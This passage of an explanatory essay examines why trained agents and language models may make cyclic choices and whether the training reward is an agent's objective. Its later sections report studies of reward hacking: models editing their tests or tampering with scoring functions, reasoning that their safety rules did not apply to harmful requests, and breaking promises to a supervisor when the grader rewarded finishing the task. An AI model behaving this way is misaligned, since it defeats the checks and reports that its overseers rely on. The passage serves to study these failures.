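Part of this trend comes from *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because it comes first or second. The researchers showed the options in random order, so a strong position bias produces cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation among the less biased models was −0.25, also not significant.

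Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting whether a model's choices will be consistent. But a model that usually picks the first option barely has preferences about the tasks, so cycles in its choices do not reflect circular preferences. When its position bias disappears, its choices become more consistent because it attends more to the options.

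Reasoning may explain much of this improvement. All six excluded models answered without reasoning first, and models that could reason had much less position bias on average. The six least capable models in the whole set also answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all reason. We therefore can't tell from the correlation how much of the improvement comes from capability and how much from reasoning.

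More capable models may also have fewer cycles because they choose more decisively. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences, but they inferred this from the same choices they used to count cycles. Each model saw each pair only once, so a model looked decisive only if its choices across different pairs fitted a ranking.

Ajayi and colleagues found no such improvement with size in their ladder experiment, where GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Even the smallest version, Nano, did better with reasoning than the full model did without it. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make small models more coherent. This is only a guess, since they tested just three sizes of one model.

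Wang and colleagues count single answers, so position bias adds cycles. Ajayi and colleagues average over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" produces a flat curve, which passes their test. If more capable models improve mainly by losing their position bias, the first experiment will show the improvement, but the second may not.

The experiments also differ in how hard the choices are. Wang and colleagues compared questions from different categories, such as a request for relationship advice and a request to explain a concept. In the ladder experiment, one small dip between neighbouring levels counted as a failure. Results were much better with easier steps. In Zhou and Ackerman's rankings, saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. The overall fit of those rankings also varied little between models, with held-out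 accuracy of 93.6 per cent for the small Qwen3.5 9B and 95.6 per cent for Qwen3.6 Plus, the best of the seven.

There is good evidence that today's stronger models make fewer circular choices between clearly different options than weak or older models do. There is much less evidence that making a model larger improves its consistency on close choices. Reasoning is a more promising explanation than size, because Ajayi and colleagues switched it on and off in the same models and found that it made most of them more consistent.

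## What could make a trained agent's preferences cyclic?

Stronger language models make fewer circular choices than weaker ones, but a count of cycles does not show what produced them. The self-torturer chooses in a circle because he ignores small differences in pain. A trained agent may instead do so because of how it turns probabilities into answers, what its training rewarded, how it learns, or how someone presents the options. Some of these causes produce a cycle that recurs whenever the agent faces the same choices, while others produce cycles only by chance.

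### Random answers

There are two common ways to turn a language model's probabilities into one answer. Under *greedy selection*, the program outputs the most probable answer. Under *sampling*, it draws an answer at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots usually do.

Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.8, B over C with probability 0.8, and A over C with probability 0.9. Greedy selection gives the ranking A, B, C. If the model samples one answer for each pair, the chance of a cycle in either direction is

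(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.064 + 0.036 = 0.10

The model's answers form a cycle 10 per cent of the time, even though its majority choices are transitive. If it answers each question nine times and we count only the majority answer, the chance of a cycle falls to about 0.1 per cent.

These cycles are noise, but they can still cost an agent money. An agent that samples its trades can lose money even with only two options, because it might pay to swap B for A and later pay to swap back.

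### Uncertainty between rankings

A cycle can last if the model's probabilities come from several rankings that disagree. For example, an equal mixture of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. The model therefore makes these three choices every time under greedy selection.

If the model samples its answer to each of the three questions independently, and gives the majority answer with probability 2/3, its answers form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because the majority answers themselves form a cycle. To reliably avoid a cycle, the model would have to pick one of the rankings and use it for all three questions.

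### Are word predictors bound to choose in cycles?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein uses both mechanisms to argue that language models are bound to have intransitive preferences. A language model asked whether it would rather do A or B estimates which answer is more likely to come next in the text, whereas a rational agent would estimate which action has the higher expected value. Goldstein thinks no word predictor can compare expected values by predicting words, because probabilities and expected values combine differently. For example, the probability that one of two incompatible outcomes happens is the sum of their probabilities, but the expected value of one or the other happening is a weighted average of their expected values.

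In Goldstein's example, a model gives 40 per cent of its probability to the ranking A-B-C and 20 per cent each to B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A. It therefore gives 60 per cent to each of the answers "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If it always selects the most probable answer (greedy selection), its choices form a cycle, and it would pay a small price for each swap. Goldstein thinks sampling is even worse, because the model can then be money-pumped whenever it gives some probability to two different rankings. It might follow one ranking on two questions and the other on the third.

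The argument assumes *semantic coherence*, meaning that the model's answers to related questions all come from one set of probabilities over what the words mean. Goldstein regards this as a requirement of ideal rationality. He also assumes that the model is uncertain about which ranking is right, because models learn to predict varied human text and training penalises extreme predictions.

These assumptions allow a cycle but don't guarantee one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30 per cent to the ranking A-B-C, 20 per cent each to A-C-B and B-A-C, and 10 per cent to each of the other three rankings. The model is semantically coherent and very uncertain, but it prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with 0.6, and A to C with 0.7, so greedy selection gives the consistent ranking A-B-C. Greedy selection also gives a consistent ranking for any model whose answers fit Bradley-Terry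 scores, however close to even its probabilities are. Nor can it produce a cycle if one ranking has more than half the probability.

Goldstein's claim about sampling is too strong as well. If a model sometimes ranks three options A-B-C and sometimes A-C-B, it always puts A first, so its choices never form a cycle. Two rankings can produce a cycle only if they disagree about the order of two options and at least one of them places a third option between those two.

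So the argument explains how a word predictor could have a lasting cycle, but it doesn't show that a word predictor must have one. Goldstein says the size of the problem depends on how much the rankings agree. The low cycle rates of current models suggest that the rankings largely agree, at least when the options are clearly different.

A model could also avoid cyclic preferences by giving up semantic coherence. It could first form preferences between A and B and between B and C, then derive its preference between A and C from those two. Goldstein objects that this would make it worse at predicting text, since some of the people whose text it learned from prefer C to A. That is a drawback for a model trained only to predict text.

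### One conversation or many

Goldstein also assumes that each question comes in a fresh conversation. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so they can affect its later answers. Goldstein accepts that nothing then prevents the model from being consistent. He distinguishes the underlying model from the agent that emerges in one conversation, which may have coherent preferences even if the model does not.

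His own example shows how this could work. If we first ask about A and B, the model picks A. Only the rankings A-B-C and C-A-B fit that answer, and A-B-C is twice as likely as C-A-B, so the model then chooses B over C and A over C. If we first ask about A and C, it picks C, which leaves B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A equally likely. Two of these put B above A, so the model then picks B over A and ends up ranking A last. The model's ranking is consistent within each conversation, but it depends partly on which question comes first.

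A model that can see its past trades can refuse to make the trade that would complete the cycle, much as a resolute agent would, but a trader who starts a new conversation for each offer can still money-pump it. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system, and that keeping conversations short might therefore be safer. An AI system that kept its own records of past trades would defeat this plan.

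### What reward training changes

Goldstein mentions that developers also train language models on human feedback, but he regards this as irrelevant because the models still answer by assigning probabilities to words. Reward does change those probabilities, however. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the ideal result of training that seeks reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour:

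π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before reward training, r(y) is its reward, and β determines how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Reward training multiplies the odds of choosing answer y over answer z by e^(β(r(y) − r(z))).

Suppose a model starts with odds of 2 to 1 for choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Reward training then doubles the odds of A over B and of B over C. If each option earns the same reward whichever option it is paired with, training must also multiply the odds of A over C by four.

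| Choice | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| B over C | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| A over C | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 |

The cycle is gone, but the odds still don't fit Bradley-Terry scores. Those would require odds of 16 to 1 for A over C. This matters less with a stronger reward. If training multiplied the odds by 10, 10 and 100 instead, the chance of a cycle from one sampled answer per pair would fall from 33 to 2 per cent.

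Reward training weakens the assumption that models are uncertain, because it pushes them towards the best answer instead of the variety of answers people give. But it doesn't remove a cycle among options that all earn the same reward. It could even create a cycle, because reward depends on the question as well as the answer. Answering "A" could earn a different reward for "A or B?" than for "C or A?". A reward that favoured A over B, B over C, and C over A would teach the model to make cyclic choices.

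### When the majority is cyclic

Such a reward could come from people who each have consistent preferences. Developers often ask annotators to compare pairs of answers, then train agents on the results. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people score three answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 1 | 3 |
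| Second person | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Third person | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each of the three voters has a clear ranking, but the majority's preferences are cyclic, like those of Bales's company board. By two votes to one, the majority prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1.

Majority preferences are cyclic only when annotators disagree in a particular way. If three annotators each picked one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. Annotators who mostly agree would produce fewer cycles, but a large collection of answers contains so many triples that some could still be cyclic.

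Munos and colleagues make three dice from the numbers 1 to 9, with the faces {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. Each die has an average of 5, and the higher roll wins. The first die beats the second in five of the nine combinations, because its 9 beats everything and its 2 and 4 each beat the 1. The second beats the third and the third beats the first, also with probability 5/9.

The dice stand for three language models, each of which picks one of its own three answers at random. The judge ranks all nine answers by number and always prefers the higher one. If preferring a model means preferring its answer more than half the time, the judge's preferences between the three models still form a cycle. If the reward were the number rolled, all three models would earn the same on average, so reward would give no reason to choose between them.

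### What a single score does with a cycle

Developers usually train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer one score, to fit the annotators' comparisons. No set of scores can represent a cyclic majority.

Halpern and colleagues explain that if a Bradley-Terry reward model has unlimited data and can give each answer any score, it ranks the answers by their average win rate against the answers in the data. In the example with three people, each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. If all three answers appear equally often, they get equal scores, and the reward model predicts an even split on every pair.

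If the answers don't appear equally often, the cycle turns into a ranking that depends on how the developers collected the data. Suppose answer 2 makes up half of the answers in the data and the others a quarter each. Answer 1 then comes first, with an average win rate of 54 per cent, because it usually beats answer 2. Answer 2 has 50 per cent and answer 3 has 46 per cent. If answer 3 were the most common, answer 2 would come first. Munos and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores depend on the mix of answers whenever the scores can't fit the preferences exactly.

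A language model trained on these scores learns a consistent ranking of the three answers, even though the annotators as a group had none. So if annotators' preferences between answers to the same question form a cycle, a language model trained with an ordinary reward model probably won't learn that cycle.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a *preference embedding*, a list of numbers arranged in pairs. With just one pair, (a, b), for each answer, the log odds that people prefer answer i to answer j are

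s(i over j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

We can picture each answer as an arrow from the centre of a circle to the point (a, b). If every arrow has length 1, s is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j, so i is more likely to win if j is less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. The sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87, so each answer beats the next one anticlockwise with a probability of about 70 per cent.

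If b is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Adding more pairs of numbers lets the embeddings represent more complicated patterns, and with enough pairs they can represent any set of pairwise preferences. The method also takes less computation than a network that reads two answers together, because it processes each answer once rather than processing every pair of answers.

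Zhang and colleagues tested this on comparisons they had deliberately arranged into cycles, using answers rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted all of the comparisons correctly, while a single-score model predicted 50 to 63 per cent. No ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the single-score model's best results were close to the maximum of 67 per cent, although Zhang and colleagues liken it to random guessing. The experiment confirms that embeddings can learn cycles, but it is not evidence that people's preferences contain them, because the researchers built the cycles themselves.

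*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these embeddings can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. With a single pair of numbers, they can't do this even for a cycle of three, because the three arrows are spread around the whole circle and no fourth arrow can have all of them within half a turn anticlockwise. More pairs help, but Huang and colleagues prove that any fixed number of pairs still fails for some cycles. They solve this by adding an ordinary score to the cyclic part.

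They then trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Cyclic embedding, better of two sizes | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Score and cyclic embedding, better of two sizes | 57.63% | 70.95% |

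The cyclic embedding alone added half a percentage point on one model and nothing on the other. The combination did slightly better, but its cyclic part may have captured some of the ordinary ranking, because its embeddings did not average to zero as the theory requires. These results give little sign that cycles matter in ordinary preference data, but they are not strong evidence that cycles are absent, because questions with one best answer are unlikely to reveal them.

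### Training against a cyclic preference model

Without a single score, a language model can't be trained to give the highest-scoring answer. Munos and colleagues instead train it towards a *Nash equilibrium*, which here means a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time. They compare the model's answer with one from a slightly different version of the model, and the model's reward is the probability that people would prefer its answer.

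In the example with three people, the target is to give each answer a third of the time. Compared with this mix, any single answer ties with itself, beats one of the others two thirds of the time and loses to the remaining one two thirds of the time, so it wins half the time on average. Halpern and colleagues note that if one answer beats every other by majority, the target is to give that answer every time.

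Such a mixture is also less sensitive to small changes in who the annotators are. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of annotators. The first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and the third prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs.

| Size of the three groups | Highest reward score | Mixture of answers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
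| 32%, 34%, 34% | Answer 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 35%, 32.5%, 32.5% | Answer 2 | 32.5%, 32.5%, 35% |

A small change in the sizes of the groups makes a reward maximiser switch completely from answer 1 to answer 2, but barely changes the mixture.

Training of this kind could give a language model a lasting cycle. When all three answers are available, the model should mix them. But when only two are available, the strategy that no rival beats is to always give the answer the majority prefers. In the example with three people, a perfectly trained model would therefore choose answer 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1 every time.

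Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the largest gain from a preference model of this type. Their embeddings had three pairs of numbers, which they treated as separate aspects of quality and rescaled so that none could dominate. Their model won 56.51 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length. A model trained similarly but with a single score won 41.92 per cent.

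The ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain this gain. With two older training methods, a model of the same size did 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points worse on the same measure when it used cyclic embeddings instead of a single score. Umer and colleagues credit their method's success to keeping the aspects of quality separate, which stops a model from raising its reward by improving one aspect at the expense of the others.

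Huang and colleagues also got better results after training, using a schedule that emphasises the ordinary score first and the cyclic part later. With preference models built on Gemma 2B, their method won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 42.1 per cent for the cyclic embedding and 40.9 per cent for a single score. Arena-Hard measures the quality of a model's answers, so it doesn't test whether the model's own choices form cycles.

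### A learner with a short memory

Cycles can also come from the way an agent learns, even if its rewards are plain numbers. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019) proves this for a learner that chooses repeatedly between two gambles. Each gamble has a fixed initial appeal equal to its average payoff. The learner remembers only its most recent payoff, which it adds to the appeal of the gamble that produced it. The difference in appeal then sets the probabilities of its next choice, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Over time, each gamble's share of the choices settles at a fixed value, and the learner counts as preferring the gamble it chooses more often.

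An example with invented payoffs shows how a cycle arises. Gamble X always pays 0.3. Gamble Y pays 20 or −20 with equal chances, for an average of 0. Gamble Z pays 20 a quarter of the time and −4 otherwise, for an average of 2.

| Pair | Chance of leaving the first after choosing it | Chance of leaving the second after choosing it | Share of choices that go to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 35% | 50% | 58.5% |
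| Y and Z | 50% | 66% | 56.9% |
| Z and X | 68% | 80% | 54.1% |

The learner prefers X to Y because it leaves Y after every loss, and Y loses half the time. It prefers Y to Z because Z loses three times out of four, even though Z has a much better average. But it prefers Z to X because X's small payoff doesn't outweigh Z's higher initial appeal, so it leaves X even more often than it leaves Z.

This cycle lasts as long as the learner keeps learning this way, but it is hard to detect. One choice from each pair would form a cycle about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for coin flips, so the cycle shows only in the long-run shares of choices within each pair.

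The cycle disappears if the learner averages many past payoffs, because the average for each gamble approaches its true mean and the learner's choices again fit one fixed score per gamble. In the example, it would rank Z first, then X, then Y. Perepelitsa intended the learner as a model of human choice. Most trained networks are quite unlike it, because their training combines many episodes and then stops. The result is more relevant to an agent that keeps adjusting to its latest outcome while it works.

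### The order of the options

The order in which a model reads the options can also produce a cycle. Zhang and colleagues explain that a language model processes each word using only the words before it, so the first option affects how it processes the second, but not the reverse. Networks trained to compare two answers produce different results when the answers swap places. Shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

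A bias towards whichever option comes first can make a model's choices cyclic. Suppose a model has Bradley-Terry scores of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, but adds 1 to the score of the first option. If we ask "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it chooses the first option 77, 77 and 65 per cent of the time, which is a cycle. If we reverse the order of each pair, it chooses the first option 69, 69 and 80 per cent of the time, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. Averaging over both orders recovers the underlying ranking, with A chosen over B 54 per cent of the time, B over C 54 per cent and A over C 58 per cent.

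Unlike sampling noise, this cycle would remain however many times the questions were repeated in the same order. It could also cost the agent money, because a trader could list first, in every offer, the item he wants to sell.

### Which cycles last?

The mechanisms respond differently when an experimenter repeats the questions and changes the order of the options.

| Cause of the cycle | Many repeats in the same order | Many repeats in both orders |
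|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a consistent ranking | Disappears | Disappears |
| Position bias | Remains | Disappears |
| Uncertainty between conflicting rankings | Remains | Remains |
| Training on a cyclic majority, pair by pair | Remains | Remains |
| Learning with a short memory | Remains | Remains |

Asking each question once, in a random order, can't separate these causes. If a cycle persists over many repeats in both orders, the experimenter can put all the questions in one conversation. A cycle that comes from uncertainty may then disappear, as in Goldstein's example, while a model trained on a cyclic majority may keep giving the cyclic answers it learned. Testing the same model before and after reward training would be more direct, because a cycle that appears only afterwards is unlikely to come from the text the model first learned to predict.

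## Is the training reward the agent's objective?

Returns are numbers, so they rank an agent's options consistently even when the agent's choices form a cycle. Suppose a maze agent can reach the red cross by three routes, on its 5th, 9th or 12th step. If the reward is +1 for reaching the cross and −0.1 for every other step, the returns are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. If the agent picks the 9-step route over the 5-step one, the 12-step route over the 9-step one, and the 5-step route over the 12-step one, no utility function fits its choices. Judged by the returns, the first two choices were mistakes, because each picked the route with the lower return.

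The reward-based standard takes the agent's objective to be maximising its training reward. Its main attraction is that a trained agent seems to come with a ranking of outcomes, which nobody has to infer from behaviour because a programmer wrote it down. The self-torturer's critics, by contrast, had to argue that some underlying good ranks the settings on his dial. The standard also isn't arbitrary, because the reward is a large part of the reason why the agent acts as it does. Every adjustment during training was meant to make high-reward behaviour more likely. If a program trained to win at chess consistently gives away its queen for nothing, most people would still call that a mistake.

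### Which goals can a reward express?

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis is true of.

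A goal can be treated as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. One can then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering everything that has happened, whereas rewards in reinforcement learning usually depend only on the latest observation and action.

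For a reward of this simpler kind to exist, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two histories that could follow it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse which is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

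u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and every history h. Applying this formula one step at a time turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. The maze agents' training, with its discount of 0.95 at every step, is a special case.

Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent makes two moves and its goal is to make them different, so that left-right and right-left are both good. Whether left or right has the higher utility as the second move depends on the first move, so a reward that depends only on the latest move can't express this goal. The designer can easily fix this by making the reward depend on the previous move as well.

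Limits on averages cause more trouble. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average.

| Plan | Speed | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 12 |
| Even chance of A or C | 3.5 | 7 |
| Even chance of B or C | 5 | 8 |

Plan C has a speed of 2 and uses 4 units. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But if we mix each with C, both mixtures are within the limit, and the mixture with B is better because it is faster. This violates the independence axiom, so no reward function can express the goal, even with a perfect memory.

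Cyclic preferences violate transitivity. Bowling and colleagues exclude them from the start, commenting that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". Their theorem therefore gives no new argument against an agent with cyclic preferences and shows only that no reward expresses them. They also consider the objection that people often choose irrationally, and reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. A defender of the reward-based standard can say the same about a trained agent, but then needs evidence other than the agent's choices that it has that goal.

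The paper also distinguishes *subjective goals*, which belong to the agent and have a reward that can be computed from what the agent observes, from *objective goals*, which belong to a designer who may observe more. Thornley and colleagues' reward for varying the length of runs expressed an objective goal, because it depended on earlier runs that the agent could not remember. The theorem covers both kinds of goal. It implies that a designer whose preferences satisfy the axioms can write a reward that ranks policies as she does. It doesn't address whether the policy that emerges from training will share her preferences.

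Some researchers don't accept the hypothesis as a starting point. David Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, later listed it as one of the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024).

### What reward does to a network

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to get. The forum post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* discusses his argument by distinguishing a success metric, which a training process uses to judge behaviour, from a target state, which an agent acts to bring about. After training ends, an agent's target state can be completely different from the success metric used to train it.

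Turner's argument starts from how the training algorithm uses the reward. In a simple version, the algorithm compares an episode's return with a predicted return. If the actual return was higher, it adjusts the network's parameters to make the episode's actions more likely in similar situations. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the difference, so the reward acts as a multiplier on an update that strengthens whatever computation produced the actions. If the maze network moved right because there was something red on the right, the update strengthens steering towards red. The network was not computing anything about reward, so there was no reward-directed computation for the update to strengthen.

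Proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return don't show that reward is a trained agent's objective, because the proofs assume, among other things, that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. The maze agents never met a maze with two unrewarded objects in training, and an agent in the real world could not try everything even once without destroying itself.

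Selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the red cross is the only red thing in the maze, every update that favours reaching the cross also favours reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible.

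I would not read the argument as showing that reward-seeking agents are impossible.

This argument refutes the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition, but it leaves open what any particular training run will produce. It is also weaker for language models than for maze agents. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders, so some of its early reasoning may already be about them, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to high scores.

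### The coin and the wall

The first experiments on goal misgeneralisation showed how far an agent's behaviour can depart from its reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward was 10 points for touching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

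In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent likewise learned to go to the corner. The same paper introduced the choice between a yellow gem and a red line that Ramanauskas and Şimşek later studied. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way.

Langosco and colleagues also built a game with keys and chests, in which only opening chests earned reward and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return.

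The most surprising result is that the two parts of the CoinRun agent appear to have learned different objectives, neither of which was the coin. The *actor* picks the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to judge whether the actor did better than expected. If the reward had become the agent's goal anywhere, the critic would be a natural place to look for it. But across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, yet the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value being at the wall.

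An agent that gets low reward may have a different goal, or it may just be incompetent. To distinguish these cases, Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing how well two kinds of explanation fit the agent's behaviour, that it is pursuing some goal or that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, they estimated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got lost when its starting point moved. The method needs a list of candidate goals, which is easy to write for a grid but very hard for anything larger.

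Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, which is a good reason to expect more varied training to bring an agent's goal closer to the reward. A defender of the reward-based standard could therefore argue that these agents were poorly trained. But an agent that has learned to run right isn't trying to get the coin, and calling its behaviour a mistake doesn't help predict what it will do next.

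The meaning of "the training reward" is also unclear in new situations. A reward of +1 for red crosses, for any cross, or for any red object would have given the same numbers throughout the maze agent's training. The program's code specifies which reward was used, but the agent never saw the code. The code also doesn't rank objects that earn nothing, so cyclic preferences among them violate no ranking. When rewards come from people's judgements, a new case may have no reward until somebody judges it. The order of training creates a similar problem, since the two-stage maze agents kept preferences from a first stage whose reward no longer applied.

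### Gaming a grader

Recent language models often get high scores in ways their developers did not want, for example by editing the tests that check their code. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. By the definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), it occurs when optimising the proxy reward used in training leads to poor results by the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Nearly the opposite happened in CoinRun, where the reward expressed what the designers wanted but the agent scored badly on it.

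Reward hacking does not necessarily show that a model wants reward, since the model may think it is solving the problem and not be thinking about reward at all. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that scores the work. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts 0.6 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning, did so far more often. In 72 per cent of hacking episodes, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale, and Thaman suggests that models often treat the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

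If hacking came from a general desire for reward, it should spread to any task with a score. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks where it could cheat. They then tested it on other coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its hacking rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The rate was already high on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", and it rose only slightly.

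The researchers also tried this on versions of the model that they had first taught a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to hack in the coding tests, which resembled the training, but on the written tasks they hacked less than the ordinary model did after the same training. This looks more like a habit tied to coding than a new overall goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduces a small environment for studying how hacking starts, treats the spread of hacking beyond code as an open question.

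In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The versions with rules learned to answer nearly as often as the ordinary model. They reasoned that their rules did not apply before giving 92 per cent of their harmful answers, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The ordinary model reasoned this way in 34 per cent of cases. Training may have changed how the models interpreted their rules rather than replacing the rules with a desire for reward, although written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what produced an answer.

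### Following what the grader wants

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit would be a reward hacker but not a reward-seeker.

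The method uses thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of a model trains on documents in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy uses its grader's supposed style more often than the other copy does, the model favors the grader's preferences over users'. The documents must include this conflict because, if they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users wanted it too.

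Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, whether these conflicted with the wishes of users or OpenAI's leadership or with European law. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

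They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these roles.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
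|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both sets of documents demanded honesty, but the model from late in training mostly ignored the demand when it came from the company's leadership and obeyed it when it came from the grader. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care about being rewarded. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their method substantially before it gave reliable results.

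They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. Both had learned to edit the files containing their tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents were about OpenAI's graders, so they may have influenced Kimi K2.5 less because another company made it. Still, the comparison suggests that two models can learn to cheat in the same way and differ greatly in how strongly a grader's preferences influence them.

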